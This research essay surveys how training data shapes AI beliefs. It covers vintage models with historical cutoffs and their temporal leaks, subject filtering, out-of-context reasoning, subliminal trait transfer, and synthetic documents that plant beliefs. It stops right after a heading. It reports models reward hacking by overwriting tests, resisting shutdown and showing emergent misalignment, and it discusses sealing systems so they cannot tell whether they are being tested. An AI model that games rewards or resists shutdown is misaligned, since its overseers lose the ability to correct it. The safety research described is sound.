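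No realistic agent is good at everything, either. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any imperfect agent whose actions depend only on its current state and goal will do arbitrarily badly, compared with the best possible agent, at some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore replaces the single guarantee with separate ones for particular actions and results. An agent that reliably buys things online must be right about what happens when it logs in or submits the order form, but it can be completely wrong about the parts of the site that its purchases never depend on.

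*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see. The extension holds if the agent's goals concern the true state of the environment. An agent whose goals concern only its observations need not know the world behind them. For example, an agent whose goal is to make its screen show a full warehouse could succeed without learning whether a warehouse exists.

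Makers can't build an agent that is broadly capable in an environment but has a false picture of it. Suppose the cranes in a simulated port fail on one lift in 20, and the makers want the agent to believe that they never fail. Given a choice between a quick plan that needs 40 perfect lifts in a row and a slow plan that needs five, an agent with that belief would choose the quick one and fail about seven times in eight. Training that rewards success will tend to remove the belief, even if the makers write in the port's manuals that the cranes never fail.

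The makers have much more freedom over what the agent believes lies outside the port. It could believe that the ships come from countries that don't exist, or that the year is 1950, as long as its goals don't depend on either. The makers have less freedom if they later put the agent in charge of a real port, where the cranes, the calendar and the countries all affect whether a shipment arrives.

The same reasoning applies to whether anyone is watching. If the makers only watch, their presence changes nothing in the port, and the theorem doesn't require the agent to have any view of them. If they restart the day whenever the agent opens a certain gate, a capable agent will have to allow for the restart, but it could treat it as a fact about the gate without concluding that somebody was responsible.

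## Leaving things out: models trained only on old or filtered text

The simplest way to make a model believe that the year is 1950 is to train it only on text written up to then. Leaving out later facts doesn't introduce contradictions into the training data, as planting a falsehood does. A text model also has no camera or microphone through which it could learn about the present. If designers can seal a system off from any part of the outside world, they should be able to do it with these "vintage" models.

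*Time Machine Experiments* pointed out that telling a modern model to ignore what it has learned is a poor substitute for leaving that material out of its training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a measurement in which this instruction still left a 52 per cent gap to true ignorance. This matters to economists because a model that seems to predict share prices from old news may only be recalling them from its training data. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys two remedies: removing names and other identifying details from the news, or training a model only on text from before the period being studied.

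### A model that stops at the end of 1930

Talkie was the largest vintage model its makers knew of when they released it in April 2026. Its 260 billion tokens of training text come from English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). The team set the cutoff at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a twin with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages, so that differences between the two models would come mainly from the text.

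To find out how well Talkie anticipates the future, the team took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising each one was to the model:

surprise = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here B is the length of the description in bytes (roughly, in characters), the sum runs over its tokens, and the result is in bits per byte. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The developers of TypewriterLM, the model with a 1913 cutoff, ran a similar test on their own list of events. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that Talkie averaged 1.138 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.605 for later ones. For a description 100 bytes long, that difference makes the later text about a hundred trillion times less probable.

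Such curves are weaker evidence of ignorance than they look, because surprise depends on wording as well as on events. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and measured their surprise at later terms. For the largest model, the Polish for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900, while NKWD, the initials of the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17. An average over thousands of events would also hide a few that the model had learned in detail.

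Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could write programs. They gave vintage models and their modern twins a standard set of problems in the programming language Python, with a few randomly chosen functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 tries at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly as they got larger. Their correct solutions were all either single simple lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples. In their best success, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by copying the line and changing a plus sign to a minus.

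Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. One changed character is weak evidence for that, but the model did write a working program in a language invented after its newest training text was published. Its makers had kept programming out of the training data, yet a few examples in the prompt were enough for the model to do a little of it.

### How later facts get in

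Temporal leakage occurs when later facts get into a model meant to know only what was written before a cutoff date. It matters most when people use vintage models to study discovery, because a single textbook from after the cutoff could spoil the experiment. Levine and colleagues want to know whether a model could arrive at inventions made after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935. They also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

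The most obvious way for later text to get into the training data is through a wrong date in a library catalogue. TypewriterLM's developers asked their model when the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, and it answered 1918, five years after its cutoff. They traced the answer to a likely source, *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The catalogue can list later volumes of a series under the year of the first, so they passed the filter. An earlier version of the model had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which the catalogue dates to 1789. Kocur had a similar problem with scans from the Internet Archive. Kocur checked nearly 4,000 of them individually and found 13 from lending collections that hold modern editions still in copyright. The date field had flagged none of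 the 13.

A correctly dated book can still contain later text. In an article on Talkie, the technology news site The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960. Libraries and scanning companies also add stamps and notices. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes prints "Digitized by Google". Translations are harder to catch. Part of Kocur's corpus came from an online library that classifies books by the period of the original work, so 79 later translations got into the corpus, along with 11 volumes of Proust translated into Polish in the late 1930s.

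Everything from before 1931 also has to be converted from paper to digital text. Conventional scanning software makes so many errors on old print that models learn from its output only 30 per cent as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raise this to about 70 per cent. Newer software, which uses AI models trained on modern text and pictures, reads old pages more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts. They are therefore building their own transcription system for historical text.

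Modern influence can also enter during the final stage of training, which is needed because a model that only continues text is not good at conversation. Talkie's makers first fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. Then they had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge Talkie's replies, and trained Talkie towards the ones it preferred. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Finally, they trained Talkie on selected conversations between it and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6. The developers concede that a modern judge inevitably makes Talkie behave in some modern ways, and an earlier version with 7 billion parameters spoke in listicles after this stage.

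TypewriterLM's developers were stricter. They accepted an answer only if its words came from the old passage behind it or from a short list of grammatical words:

words(answer) ⊆ words(passage) ∪ A

A is that short list, which contains words like "the" and "thou". This rule kept modern vocabulary out of the answers, but modern AI still helped make the examples. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand, and people checked them. TypewriterLM then learned to write questions itself, and a modern model selected the results that were coherent enough to keep. Choosing examples conveys much less information than writing them, but over 287,860 examples it could still pass on some modern taste.

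Filters for this stage can also target the wrong facts. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models with recent cutoffs, for use in economics. The developers had a small modern model, GPT-5 nano, remove fine-tuning examples that contained time-sensitive facts. But they told it to keep the statement "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering", reasoning that a historical fact about software won't go out of date. React 18, a tool for building web pages, came out in 2022. If an example like this got through, a model with a 2013 cutoff would learn about a product released nine years after that cutoff.

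### Why filters miss some of it

Talkie's makers screened its training text with a classifier that checks each document for short word sequences that don't belong before 1931, but it missed some. The 7-billion-parameter version clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, his programme of economic reform, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War and its immediate aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany. The leaked information is patchy: in one published answer, Talkie correctly names Roosevelt as president in 1936 but dates his Emergency Banking Act to 1935, two years late.

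Kocur's account of cleaning the Polish corpus shows why a stricter filter isn't an easy solution. Many words that look modern are old. Stalin was a surname in the press of 1914, and nearly 73,000 of the documents mention telephones. Dates can also mislead a filter, since a 1908 newspaper could report a loan that would be paid off in 1968, and the scanning software had turned 1289 in an encyclopedia into 1989. A filter that rejected every such document would throw away a lot of genuine nineteenth-century text, including some of what people then expected of the future.

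Kocur therefore read samples by hand, dropped the unreliable words from the list, and made the filter require a second sign of modernity where the first was weak. The final rules and the removal of duplicates excluded 3,733 documents, about 2.5 per cent of the text. The number of documents containing "hitler" fell from 331 to zero. Kocur estimates that later text still makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus, all of it in the online library's transcriptions, and warns that there may be more. A modern book that avoids modern words and never mentions a date would pass every content-based test.

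Even these small percentages amount to a lot of text, because the corpora are large. In Kocur's 3.1 billion words, they come to between one and twelve million words. If only one token in 10,000 of Talkie's training text were modern, that would still be 26 million tokens, or about 200 books, and a reader could learn who won the Second World War from far less.

### How much the models know about their future

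TypewriterLM's developers tested for leaks directly. They asked several vintage models whether they knew of 1,744 particular events and what had happened in each. A modern model marked the answers. Under the looser of two standards, an answer counted if it added at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question. The models tested included TypewriterLM, Talkie, GPT-1900, which was meant to know nothing from after 1900, and two small models of nineteenth-century English, Mr. Chatterbox and TimeCapsuleLLM.

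| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Earlier events known | Later events known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

(The figures for Talkie, TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 are for versions fine-tuned to answer questions; TypewriterLM has two, and the table gives the one trained on more examples.)

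The leaks look negligible at first. Talkie gave some correct information about roughly nine of 1,025 later events, and TypewriterLM did so for about seven of 1,168. Some of these may be lucky guesses. Under the stricter standard, which also required the correct year, Talkie got none right and TypewriterLM got about one.

But a model can score well on this test because it has learned almost nothing. TimeCapsuleLLM had no leaks, but it had also learned almost nothing about its own period. A fairer measure might divide a model's knowledge of later events by its knowledge of earlier ones, which gives about 1.7 per cent for Talkie and 3 per cent for TypewriterLM. With so few leaked events, this difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that TypewriterLM's stricter methods produced a tighter seal. Both leak rates would probably rise in larger models that learned more from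 the same text, and TypewriterLM's developers expect leakage to get worse with scale. They also note that their test can't detect social attitudes from after 1913, because these have no date attached.

Ranke-4B is a family of models built by economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. The models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain that the team uses only text from before the cutoff in both stages of training, so in principle no modern judge or modern examples shape the answers. They report that models built this way reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of their period more reliably, but they give no figure for leakage. TypewriterLM's developers were also careful at every stage and still found leaks when they tested, so Ranke-4B probably has some too.

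Hobbyists and small teams now also build vintage models. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, the year Albert Einstein published special relativity. According to its description, its knowledge includes Max Planck's early work but not the photon. According to the page for a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base model includes some data from after 1900, and the related model's developers went back to a cleaner base. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model with 340 million parameters and a 1900 cutoff that cost about 80 dollars. Constantin calls limiting the text to a particular year "error prone", and other developers have had the same difficulty.

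### What the models believe instead

The largest of Kocur's Polish models, which has 349 million parameters and only continues text, tends to fill gaps with the nearest thing it learned in training, without indicating that anything is missing. When prompted for the year the Berlin Wall fell, it gave 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently treating the EU as a dynastic union. When prompted about the heaviest fighting of the 1944 Warsaw Uprising, it referred to the uprising of 1830.

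Kocur deliberately left out the Berlin Wall but did not choose the crown prince. Omission can prevent a model from holding a particular belief, but it gives the makers little control over what the model believes instead. If they want a particular false answer, they have to add something.

Talkie's forecasts have a similar quality. Asked about 2026, it described a Europe of a billion people, crossed by iron railways, with steamships that take ten days between London and New York. The fastest liners of 1930 took about five. A text collection that ends in 1930 also contains a great deal of writing from earlier decades, and Talkie seems to have based its forecasts partly on that writing. Its makers set the latest date its training text covered, but they couldn't make it answer like a person living in that year.

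When asked whether a second world war was coming, Talkie answered that it was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though The Decoder reports that it also warned of smouldering animosities in Europe. Yet some details of the Second World War had leaked into the model. The right question can evidently bring them out, but they don't inform its general predictions. If belief requires consistent behaviour, Talkie doesn't quite believe either that the war took place or that it won't. Makers who relied on its answer about the future would wrongly conclude that no later facts had leaked in.

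A vintage model also picks up the other beliefs of its period. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements. Given an opening phrase about "the Jewish question in Galicia", the 107-million-parameter model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper, and the largest model invented population figures that contradicted each other. With neutral openings, about 12 per cent of the largest model's 2,577 continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced, too few for a reliable rate. A developer could filter out the prejudice, but the model would then give historians a less accurate picture of the period.

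Choosing the period still leaves much to chance, because a model's picture of 1913, for example, depends on which library supplied the text. Nearly four fifths of the Polish text comes from the digital library of one university in Kraków, so the models learn from what that library happened to collect and scan. TypewriterLM relies even more on one source, with almost 98 per cent of its text coming from books in Harvard's library.

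### Removing a subject instead of a period

*Deep Ignorance* filtered documents by content, since texts on dual-use biology are scattered among ordinary papers on medicine and microbiology and can't be separated by date. A list of technical terms flagged suspicious documents, and a trained classifier selected which of those to remove. The paper then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what was left.

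The main attraction of this method is that the ignorance lasts. Developers more often try to suppress dangerous knowledge after training, by teaching the model to refuse or to forget. Much of the knowledge then stays in the parameters, where a little further training can bring it back. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it almost from the beginning. In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, training on the equivalent of more than 2,000 books failed to restore the missing knowledge. An attacker who has that much text on the subject and can use it may not need the model.

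The weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Removing a subject from the training data removes the facts but leaves the general ability to read about a new subject and reason about it. Talkie's decoding function is a harmless example of this. Makers can create a lasting gap in what a model remembers, but to keep it ignorant in use they must also control everything it reads, and a model that isn't allowed to read anything new is not very useful as an assistant. A capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from related ones that the filter left in.

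Filtering by subject therefore works better for its original purpose, withholding dangerous knowledge, than for controlling what a model takes to be real. If a model trained without dangerous biology confidently makes up answers, as the Polish model did about the Berlin Wall, those answers still can't be used as instructions. Filtering would be much less reliable for a maker who wanted the model to keep believing that the subject didn't exist, because a single search result could correct it.

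### What ignorance costs

Filtering out dual-use biology didn't reduce general ability, but leaving out nearly a century of text reduces it a great deal. Talkie did worse on average than its modern twin on standard tests, although the two did about equally well on understanding language and working with numbers. Removing questions that were unfair because they were about things that didn't exist in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that most of the rest comes from garbled transcriptions and from the mixture of subjects in old books. If so, better scanning would close part of the remaining gap without weakening the seal.

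A model's score depends on a test's language as well as its subject. In one common test, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday activity. On questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking or fishing, Talkie scored 51.2 per cent and Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of its size, scored 66.2. TypewriterLM's developers then rewrote some of these questions in the style of an earlier century, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Talkie's score rose slightly, to 52.3, and Qwen's fell to 54.0. On this test, at least, much of Talkie's apparent lack of common sense was unfamiliarity with modern English.

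Old text is also scarce. TypewriterLM's training went through its 54 billion tokens about two and a half times because its sources had no more text. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would still be far behind the models of 2026. A more recent cutoff sacrifices much less capability. The economists' models, which have up to 4 billion parameters and a separate version for each month from 2013 to 2024, were trained on a trillion tokens of web text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reports that they approach the performance of unrestricted models of similar size but lag behind on several tasks.

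How much ability a model loses therefore depends on how much other text has to be removed along with the unwanted facts. Dangerous biology is a narrow subject, and a model can do nearly everything else without it. The idea that a situation might be staged is much more widespread. A model with a 1930 cutoff has no training text about tests of AI systems, which should make it less likely to suspect that it is in one. But its training text includes plays, detective stories, reports of confidence tricks, and very probably Descartes's argument about a deceiving demon. To remove every trace of the idea, its makers would have to take out most of literature and a good part of the law reports.

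## Information that training data carries without its authors' knowledge

Suppose the makers of a sealed system remove everything they want to remove from its training data, including every misdated book. Premise 3 is that the makers know what their data contains and what the system will learn from it. Even if they have read every word, they may be wrong about what the system will learn.

If a vintage model learns about the New Deal from a misdated volume, that is a leak, because the information came from outside the intended text. A model can also work something out from text its makers did mean to supply. This is an unforeseen lesson, and it leaves the seal intact. Both break the makers' control, because the system comes to believe something they didn't choose. A better filter can stop a leak, but it may not stop an unforeseen lesson, which can depend on thousands of documents without being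 stated in any of them.

### A city known only by its distances

*Deep Ignorance* removed documents about a dangerous subject, which leaves open whether a model could reconstruct a missing fact from hints in the remaining documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with geography. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on sentences giving the distance or direction between a place called "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One sentence placed City 50337 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The researchers hid five cities this way, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, with about 5,000 sentences for each. They added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

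The researchers then asked the model which city it was, with none of the training sentences in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. On average it named the right city 56 per cent of the time. On questions about local food, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, it gave the right option a probability of 57 per cent. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for conclusions like this, whose steps don't appear in the text the model is processing. Some of the reasoning may happen during training itself.

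The makers of this data could have found Paris too. Each distance puts the hidden city on a circle around a known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third circle shows which is right. Since the distances are noisy, the best estimate is the point x that minimises

Σ (d(x, c_i) − r_i)²

Here c_i is a known city, r_i is the stated distance to it, and d(x, c_i) is its true distance from x. Anyone with a globe and some string could do this calculation, but only if they suspected there was something to find. A large corpus allows more such calculations than anyone could try.

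Reading the sentences one at a time wouldn't help. In another task, the model saw the results of single coin tosses and had to learn how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 essentially failed at both the coin and city tasks when the researchers put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of training it on them.

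GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, though neither was reliable on the harder ones. The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published scores on the hidden cities task. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reused the task, but to study how the inference works inside a network. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) taught five models new facts about invented people, such as where they lived. The models drew false conclusions as readily as true ones. If the training data paired each city with the wrong language, they extended the wrong pairing to new people.

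Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, described a more worrying case in an interview with Qureshi (2026). His team trained a ChatGPT-style model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup and composer. Each was true of many people, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. Afterwards the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and talked of expanding Germany, although the team had kept politics out of the data. The method also worked with early US presidents, about whom the model had read much less.

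Eleven independent facts, each true of one person in ten, are enough to narrow the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived down to about one, since each fact supplies log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Evans concedes that a person reading the list might well guess Hitler, but an obscure historical figure would be harder to guess. A filter that checks one example at a time would pass all 90 examples on the list.

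Models can also draw conclusions about the documents themselves. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier findings that models learn more from sources that the rest of the training data shows to be reliable.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

Evans and his colleagues also discovered a case in which reading the data wouldn't help, however much time the makers had. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model (the teacher) passes a trait to another (the student) through data that has no visible connection with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct the teacher to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune the student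 on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. The student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when they ask for its favourite animal.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same parameters, and a short piece of mathematics suggests why. Call the shared parameters θ₀. A small training step that gives the teacher its trait moves it to

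θ_T = θ₀ + εδ

where δ is the direction of the step and ε its size. The teacher's outputs on any input, including lists of numbers, now differ from the original model's by about εJδ. Here J is the table of slopes that shows how each output responds to each parameter. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one step towards matching the teacher's outputs:

Δθ_S = ηε JᵀJδ

where η sets the length of the student's step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether the two models moved in similar directions, multiply the directions together:

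δ · Δθ_S = ηε ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side contains a square, so it can't be negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the trait, whatever the inputs are about, and it usually points at least slightly towards it. The proof depends on the shared starting point because δ and J both describe the network at θ₀. A student that starts elsewhere may have to change its parameters quite differently to produce the same numbers.

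This argument covers a single step, while real training takes thousands, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes. The argument also doesn't establish how large the effect will be. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes more specifically that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to its activations that has the same effect as the teacher's instruction. This would explain why only some traits pass from teacher to student, since the vector has to be meaningful to the student.

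Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each table of original parameters W₀ alone and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are two narrow tables, α scales the correction, and the rank r sets how much detail the correction can hold. A liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. At much higher ranks, or when training changed all the parameters, the effect faded. The effect also depended on the opening instruction. One student, trained under an instruction that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under the same instruction, but in only 0.9 per cent under one that called it Qwen. A tester who used only the second instruction would have missed the preference.

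*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect under more conditions than either the theory or Nief's team had suggested. Transfer occurred in a small model, Pythia-160M, with all the parameters changing, and between models with different starting parameters, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any untreated comparison model. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent did. The median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second. But one student in the second group gained 61.1 points, so designers can't rely on different starting parameters to prevent transfer.

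The same team looked for the signal in the numbers. They counted how often the teacher began an answer with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The random lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another model family. A reader who counted the numbers could therefore sometimes discover that certain ones were too common, but could not tell from the counts that the excess meant "elephant", because that connection exists only inside the models.

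In another version, the student wrote its own continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. The student still picked up the teacher's preference after the researchers removed passages that mentioned the animal. The effect fell sharply when they also left animal names out of the probabilities. Much of the signal was therefore fairly easy to find in the probabilities, but designers who checked only the text would have missed it.

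Programs can identify a teacher model's traits better than people reading its training data can. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovered a teacher's trait from the data by searching for a suitable prompt, and it also identifies such traits from the changes that training made to the student model. The second method works only after the student has learned the trait.

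Whether subliminal learning counts as a leak depends on where the teacher got its trait. If the makers put it there, the student has learned an unforeseen lesson from their own material. If the teacher is a modern model that learned from the web, its numbers could bring a little of the outside world past a filter that checks only words. This matters for vintage models, whose makers use modern models to judge or select examples. Selection alone can be enough. A method called logit-linear selection takes existing answers and keeps those with the highest values of

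log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

Here y is the answer, x the question, and s an instruction such as "you love owls". The score is high if the instruction makes the answer more likely. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) lists selection by this score among the ways to pass on a trait, even though the biased model writes none of the data. The selection behind TypewriterLM was much milder, and the model that did it had different starting parameters. So any effect is probably small, but the developers' rule about old vocabulary couldn't have excluded it.

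### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century character

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on "weird generalisation" in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. Anyone could understand this training data. After fine-tuning, the model answered even questions unrelated to birds as though it were living in the nineteenth century.

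According to Evans, fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A person from Audubon's time and a modern assistant that is old-fashioned only about birds would fit the new answers equally well. The model's earlier training text contains many examples of the first and hardly any of the second, so its prior favours the first. The same reasoning may explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving malicious advice on other subjects. If so, what a model learns from fine-tuning depends on its earlier training. An agent never trained on nineteenth-century text couldn't have adopted that century's outlook, which is one advantage of a small, hand-built world.

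A maker who knew about birds would notice that the bird names were old, and might guess that some other old-fashioned habits would follow. But Clarke and colleagues found that the effect of these names also depends on the rest of the data. They put the name Michael in front of each request that had an outdated answer, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". After training on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B showed a nineteenth-century character in 8.1 per cent of its answers to Michael on general questions. They then added 20,000 requests from James and Alice, answered with bird names from the same book that are still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9 per cent, while the rate for other names stayed low.

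They suggest a simple model of why harmless data had this effect. Let w_task be how strongly the network connects the old-fashioned character with naming birds, and w_name how strongly it connects the character with Michael. The outdated examples always contain both, so they require only that

w_task + w_name = 1

Training on these examples alone tends to put most of the weight on the task, so a question about something else doesn't bring out the character. The modern examples have the task without Michael or the character, so they require w_task = 0. That leaves w_name = 1, and any question from Michael now brings out the character. The same thing happened with lists of numbers. Lists from a teacher told to answer in German had no effect alone, but after the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, the student answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time.

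Designers may therefore inspect a batch of documents, or even train a trial model on it, and correctly conclude that the batch is harmless alone, yet still misjudge its effect in the full corpus.

### Documents that describe cheating

A system's makers might reasonably include warnings about how AI systems go wrong in its training data. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether such text changes behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that any program passes it. The team had a model write two large collections of documents, one about a Claude that always hacks its rewards and one about a Claude that never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it.

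The team then trained several models further on one collection or the other. Before this training, the largest model in one series hacked its rewards in 4.7 per cent of responses to a set of tempting tasks. The rate rose to 9.1 per cent after training on the first collection and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on the second. In a separate model, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent with the first collection and fell to 2.9 per cent with the second.

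Anyone who read these documents would have seen what they were about, and most people could have guessed the direction of their effect, but the details were harder to foresee. One model in the series didn't hack more after the first collection, and the team doesn't know why. The second collection, meant to discourage cheating, made the largest model reason about maximising reward more often (2.2 per cent of responses, up from 0.5). Hu and colleagues think this is because some of its documents argued that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximise reward. The model apparently learned the argument's premise, that reward is worth maximising, as well as its conclusion.

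The team put up to 150 million tokens at the end of pre-training, which probably exaggerated the effect. Realistic further training removed nearly all the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting tests, though some milder effects remained. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a larger test, in which 6.9-billion-parameter models were pre-trained with varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. More text about misbehaving AI led to more misbehaviour, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced the misbehaviour rate from 45 per cent to 9. Later training weakened both effects without eliminating them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls the harmful version self-fulfilling misalignment, because a system trained on text about treacherous AIs may come to expect that it will be treacherous too. Developers can also write documents to instil chosen beliefs through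 the same mechanism.

### Predicting what a model will learn

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills had unexpectedly made a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest. Until recently researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising effects, too few to test any theory of them. Ye and colleagues automated the search. Their programs proposed small datasets of about 150 questions and answers, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each, and favoured those that looked ordinary but had effects that AI judges failed to guess. They found 6,575 datasets that increased one of eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and answering as if from the nineteenth century. One dataset of everyday questions and helpful answers makes the model apologise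 repeatedly when criticised.

The team showed 64 of the datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, but random guessing would have scored 50, because most of the datasets produced several behaviours. A leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86 per cent of the time. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57, against 12.5 for guessing. The 86 per cent somewhat overstates the model's skill, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which was true of two thirds of the datasets.

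This is still progress. In February 2026, *From Data to Behavior* reported that neither leading models nor people could effectively spot the signals in its own datasets, though the two sets of data are too different for a direct comparison. Since Ye's team searched for surprising cases, ordinary training data should be easier to predict.

Some of the spread also follows a regular pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models on unsafe medical advice, for example, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on home repairs. The two rates fitted a line:

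Φ⁻¹(p_other) = a + b Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the rate of unsafe answers in the subject the model trained on, p_other is the rate in the other subject, and Φ⁻¹ is a standard function that stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1. For a given pair of subjects, the slope b was about the same across model families and sizes. Makers who have measured it on a small model can therefore estimate how far the behaviour will spread in a large one, but only for subjects they have thought to test, such as home repairs.

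The makers of a sealed system can also train a small model on their data to see what effect the data has. In Ye's experiments, 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the team tried, some of them several times larger than the first. For the datasets whose effect none of the AI judges had guessed, the figure was 53 per cent. Some datasets also failed to produce their effect when the team trained the same model on them again, so a trial run that finds nothing wrong doesn't guarantee that the final run will be free of problems.

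## Planting false beliefs through training documents

Filtering can leave a model ignorant of the fall of the Berlin Wall, but it doesn't determine what the model will say about the wall instead. Makers who want a model to believe a particular falsehood have to train it on that falsehood. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) further trains a model on machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true, so that the model comes to believe it. Hu and colleagues used SDF to change how often a model cheated by training it on documents about cheating, and other researchers have used it to plant false claims about golf, cakes and gravity.

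### How to write a belief into a model

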